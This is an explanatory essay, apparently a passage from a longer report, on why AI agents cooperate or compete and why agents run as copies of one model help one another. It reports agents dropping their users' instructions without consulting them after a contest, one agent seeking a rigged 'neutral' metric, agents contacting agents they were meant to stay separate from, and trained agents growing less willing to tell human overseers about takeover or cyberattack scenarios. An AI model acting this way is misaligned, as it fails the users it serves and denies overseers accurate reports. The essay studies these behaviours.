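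Real copies fall somewhere between the two columns. A language model usually picks its words with some randomness, and if that were the only source of uncertainty, ten copies would behave like ten independent people. But copies given the same prompt often do the same thing even when they have countless options. In one of Anthropic's groups, 18 of 30 agents separately chose the same name for their branch of a software project. If ten copies make a shared choice on just one occasion in ten and choose independently on the rest, the chance that all of them defect rises from 1 to about 7 per cent.

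Agents can do a lot of damage when they compete for something scarce. In one run, agents sharing a limited computer system sent it 2.4 million job requests, and it accepted 117. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to differ from one another more than those in its test groups did, because they will have more varied instructions and histories and will run on different companies' models.

Groups of copies also make it hard to see why agents cooperate. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) used a game in which a group must raise a target sum to avoid the risk of a loss. Most of the five models tested gave roughly a fair share at every level of risk, including zero. A group of copies that all follow the rule "give a fair share" can look exactly like a group that has weighed the risk. The study therefore also placed a single model with five scripted partners, and mixed two models in one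 group. Data on how people respond to risk would not help predict the behaviour of an agent that follows a fixed rule.

### Knowing the norms without acting on them

Anthropic attributes these failures to the gap mentioned earlier between inheriting the content of human norms and being disposed to act on them. Every model it tested understood in the abstract that sources have their own motives and that a consensus can be wrong, but the models did not tend to act on this without a prompt.

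In one of its experiments, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, and each decisive fact was known to only one agent. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. Groups of Mythos 5 did so about 85 per cent of the time, and groups of the other models between 17 and 36 per cent.

But Anthropic points out that human groups fail in the same way. People in a discussion tend to repeat what everyone already knows and keep quiet about facts that would upset an agreement. A prediction based on studies of human groups would have been right about most of the models on this test, while one based on what people write about good decisions would have been wrong. Perhaps some models did inherit a human disposition, the common one rather than the one people recommend.

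The test with conflicting orders also has no human comparison. Three contractors with incompatible instructions, no shared manager and no idea who the others were might also start a feud. Mythos 5's truces show that a model can acquire some disposition to make peace, but Anthropic has shown that this disposition doesn't come automatically with knowledge of cooperation.

*Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative* (2026), from Google DeepMind, attributes poor cooperation to the usual way of building agents, which treats the world as a fixed source of feedback. Once developers release many such agents, the agents change the world they learned from. Piche and colleagues' greedy coin-splitting agents are a small example. People grow up among others who react to them, but a model that learns about human society only from text may learn its rules without that experience.

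### Why agents might make sacrifices for one another

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately helped one another, and some lowered their own scores by doing so. By contrast, o3 withheld information that it could have shared at no loss to itself. According to i24NEWS's *AI Agents Are Learning To Work Together* (2026), Or Rubin, a sociology researcher at Tel Aviv University, has proposed three explanations for why the agents helped: human writing about solidarity, trained agreeableness, and training in groups.

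Solidarity, the first explanation, would be the clearest case of transfer from human data. Books and newspapers contain many people who give something up for their comrades, and an agent in a group may follow the same pattern. *Liquid intelligence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects to the related idea that the agents were altruistic, on the grounds that their concern did not extend to the people running the company. That is a good argument against general benevolence but a weaker one against solidarity, because strikers and soldiers in human stories make sacrifices for their own side, often against the people in charge. The harder problem for this explanation is that other models were trained on much the same stories and fought over a programming language.

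Agreeableness comes from further training. Human raters tend to reward assistants for being helpful and accommodating, so an agent may give in when other agents press it. Rubin cites an agent that doubted whether a sacrifice was worthwhile and agreed only after others urged it repeatedly. OpenAI also admits that its agents are not discerning enough about whom they collaborate with. On this account, the agents treated each other as they would treat a customer. The account is less able to explain why some agents offered unrequested help and others refused to join in.

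OpenAI favours the third explanation. It believes that such collaboration began as a generalisation from multi-agent training, in which agents work on a task together (*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). It also found that contact between agents that were supposed to be separate became more common during one training run, which suggests that reward training strengthened the behaviour, whatever first produced it.

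Agents trained in groups can be rewarded for their own results or for the group's total. An agent rewarded for its own result can learn that other agents are useful and that helping them brings help in return. This would explain why agents exchange help, but not why one would give up its own score. A reward for the group's total can explain both.

Suppose an agent has a 25 per cent chance of completing its own task, but can abandon it to raise the chances of five colleagues by 15 percentage points each. If the agent is rewarded with one point for completing its own task, it loses 0.25 points on average by abandoning it. If the reward is the group's total, it gains 0.75 − 0.25, or 0.5 points. An imitator might make this sacrifice 37 per cent of the time. Under the earlier formula for adding a reward, with a penalty strength of 0.25 and the same human data, rewarding the agent's own result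 lowers that rate to 18 per cent, and rewarding the group's total raises it to 81 per cent.

OpenAI has not published the rewards it used, but another company has tested a group reward. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a single network to run small organisations, acting as the chief executive and up to eight specialists. Every action by every agent received the same credit, based on the organisation's overall result. As training went on, the agents reasoned more about one another and offered more help. The share of projects in which they reviewed each other's work rose from 40 to 67 per cent.

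Yet the group reward did not make the model more cooperative in every setting. In separate tests of collective action, its cooperation varied with the incentives and with whether anyone enforced the rules. This makes it less likely that training in groups produces general selflessness, and more likely that it produces a narrower habit of helping colleagues. The Avalon agents also belonged to one organisation with one goal, whereas the OpenAI agents had separate tasks, so the habit would have had to generalise further in the OpenAI agents.

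Two other explanations depend on the agents being copies. The first is that an agent might help a copy because it expects the copy to make the same choice. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* had nine models play a single-round prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar their partner was to them. Six always defected at 0 per cent similarity and always cooperated at 100 per cent, completing the switch somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 Mini defected throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at 80 per cent similarity but never at 100 per cent.

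The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own gain and seldom about the common good. Such reasoning can support an exchange that benefits both copies. It gives less support for cooperation when an agent already knows it will lose, because nothing its copies do will restore its score. To cooperate, the agent would have to keep a bargain that it would have accepted before knowing which copy would lose.

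*Liquid intelligence* suggests instead that the agents hardly distinguished between themselves and other agents. Developers reward a model, and an agent is only one use of it, so training gives the model little reason to treat text from a friendly agent differently from its own notes. An agent could then take up another agent's plan as part of its own work without deciding to be generous. The essay describes this hypothesis as unproven. It also cites an informal test as a reason to doubt the multi-agent explanation. In that test, OpenAI's Sol treated copies of itself in a public goods game much as the older GPT-4.1 Nano did. But a model could habitually help colleagues with a job without showing that habit in a game about points.

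### What would tell the explanations apart

Rubin's three explanations predict different responses in new situations.

| Test | Human writing | Agreeableness | Group reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague needs help but doesn't ask | Some help | Little help | Help if the group gains |
| A colleague asks for a sacrifice that costs the group more than it gains | Depends on how the situation is described | Help, especially under pressure | Refusal |
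| The same model before any training in groups | Already helps | Already helps when asked | Helps much less |
| The one in need is a person outside the group | Help, unless the person seems to be an opponent | Help when asked | No help unless training rewarded it |

One experiment could combine the first two tests. An agent could give up its own 25 per cent chance of success to bring its colleagues a total gain of either 75 or 15 percentage points, and the colleagues could either plead for help or stay silent. If pleading doubled the rate of sacrifice and the size of the gain made no difference, agreeableness would be the better explanation. If the agent helped silent colleagues for a gain of 75 points and refused all pleas for a gain of 15, group reward would be the better explanation. Changing "comrades" to "processes" while keeping the numbers fixed would show how much the agent's behaviour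 depends on human stories.

Further versions could test the explanations that involve copies. If the agent helps because it reasons about copies of itself, it should help less when told that its colleagues run on a different model. If it barely separates itself from others, it should respond to a plan in the same way whether the plan appears as its own note or as a message from another agent.

Several causes could act together. A model needs training on human writing to understand a plea for sacrifice, and further training could make it more likely to comply. Comparing models before and after group training is therefore the most valuable of these tests, though only OpenAI can run it for the July agents.

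### Loyal to each other

People who use agents need to know whether the agents will cooperate with them or with each other. In some of Anthropic's runs, Mythos 5 agents had conflicting instructions from three users and settled the dispute with a contest to see which programming language performed best. One agent looked for a measure that would seem neutral but favour its own language. The losing agents conceded gracefully and dropped their users' instructions, so two of the three users did not get what they had asked for, and nobody had consulted them. In other runs, the agents explained the conflict and asked a person to step in, which served the users better.

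Zarov and colleagues looked for the same problem in their trained organisations. Throughout training, no agents took control from people or joined a cyberattack, and at least 99 per cent of the engineers refused to sign a falsified safety report. But in the takeover and cyberattack scenarios, the agents became less likely to tell human overseers what was happening as training went on. In the third scenario, which tested whistleblowing, reporting fell and then recovered.

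People also keep quiet about their colleagues' misconduct, but human text alone cannot explain the agents' decline in reporting, because it appeared during the group training. Zarov and colleagues suspect that it happened because the training didn't reward reporting to outsiders. They haven't isolated the cause, but they plan to try rewarding such reports. OpenAI is building training tasks that teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. Either change could make an agent less cooperative with other agents and more useful to the person it works for.
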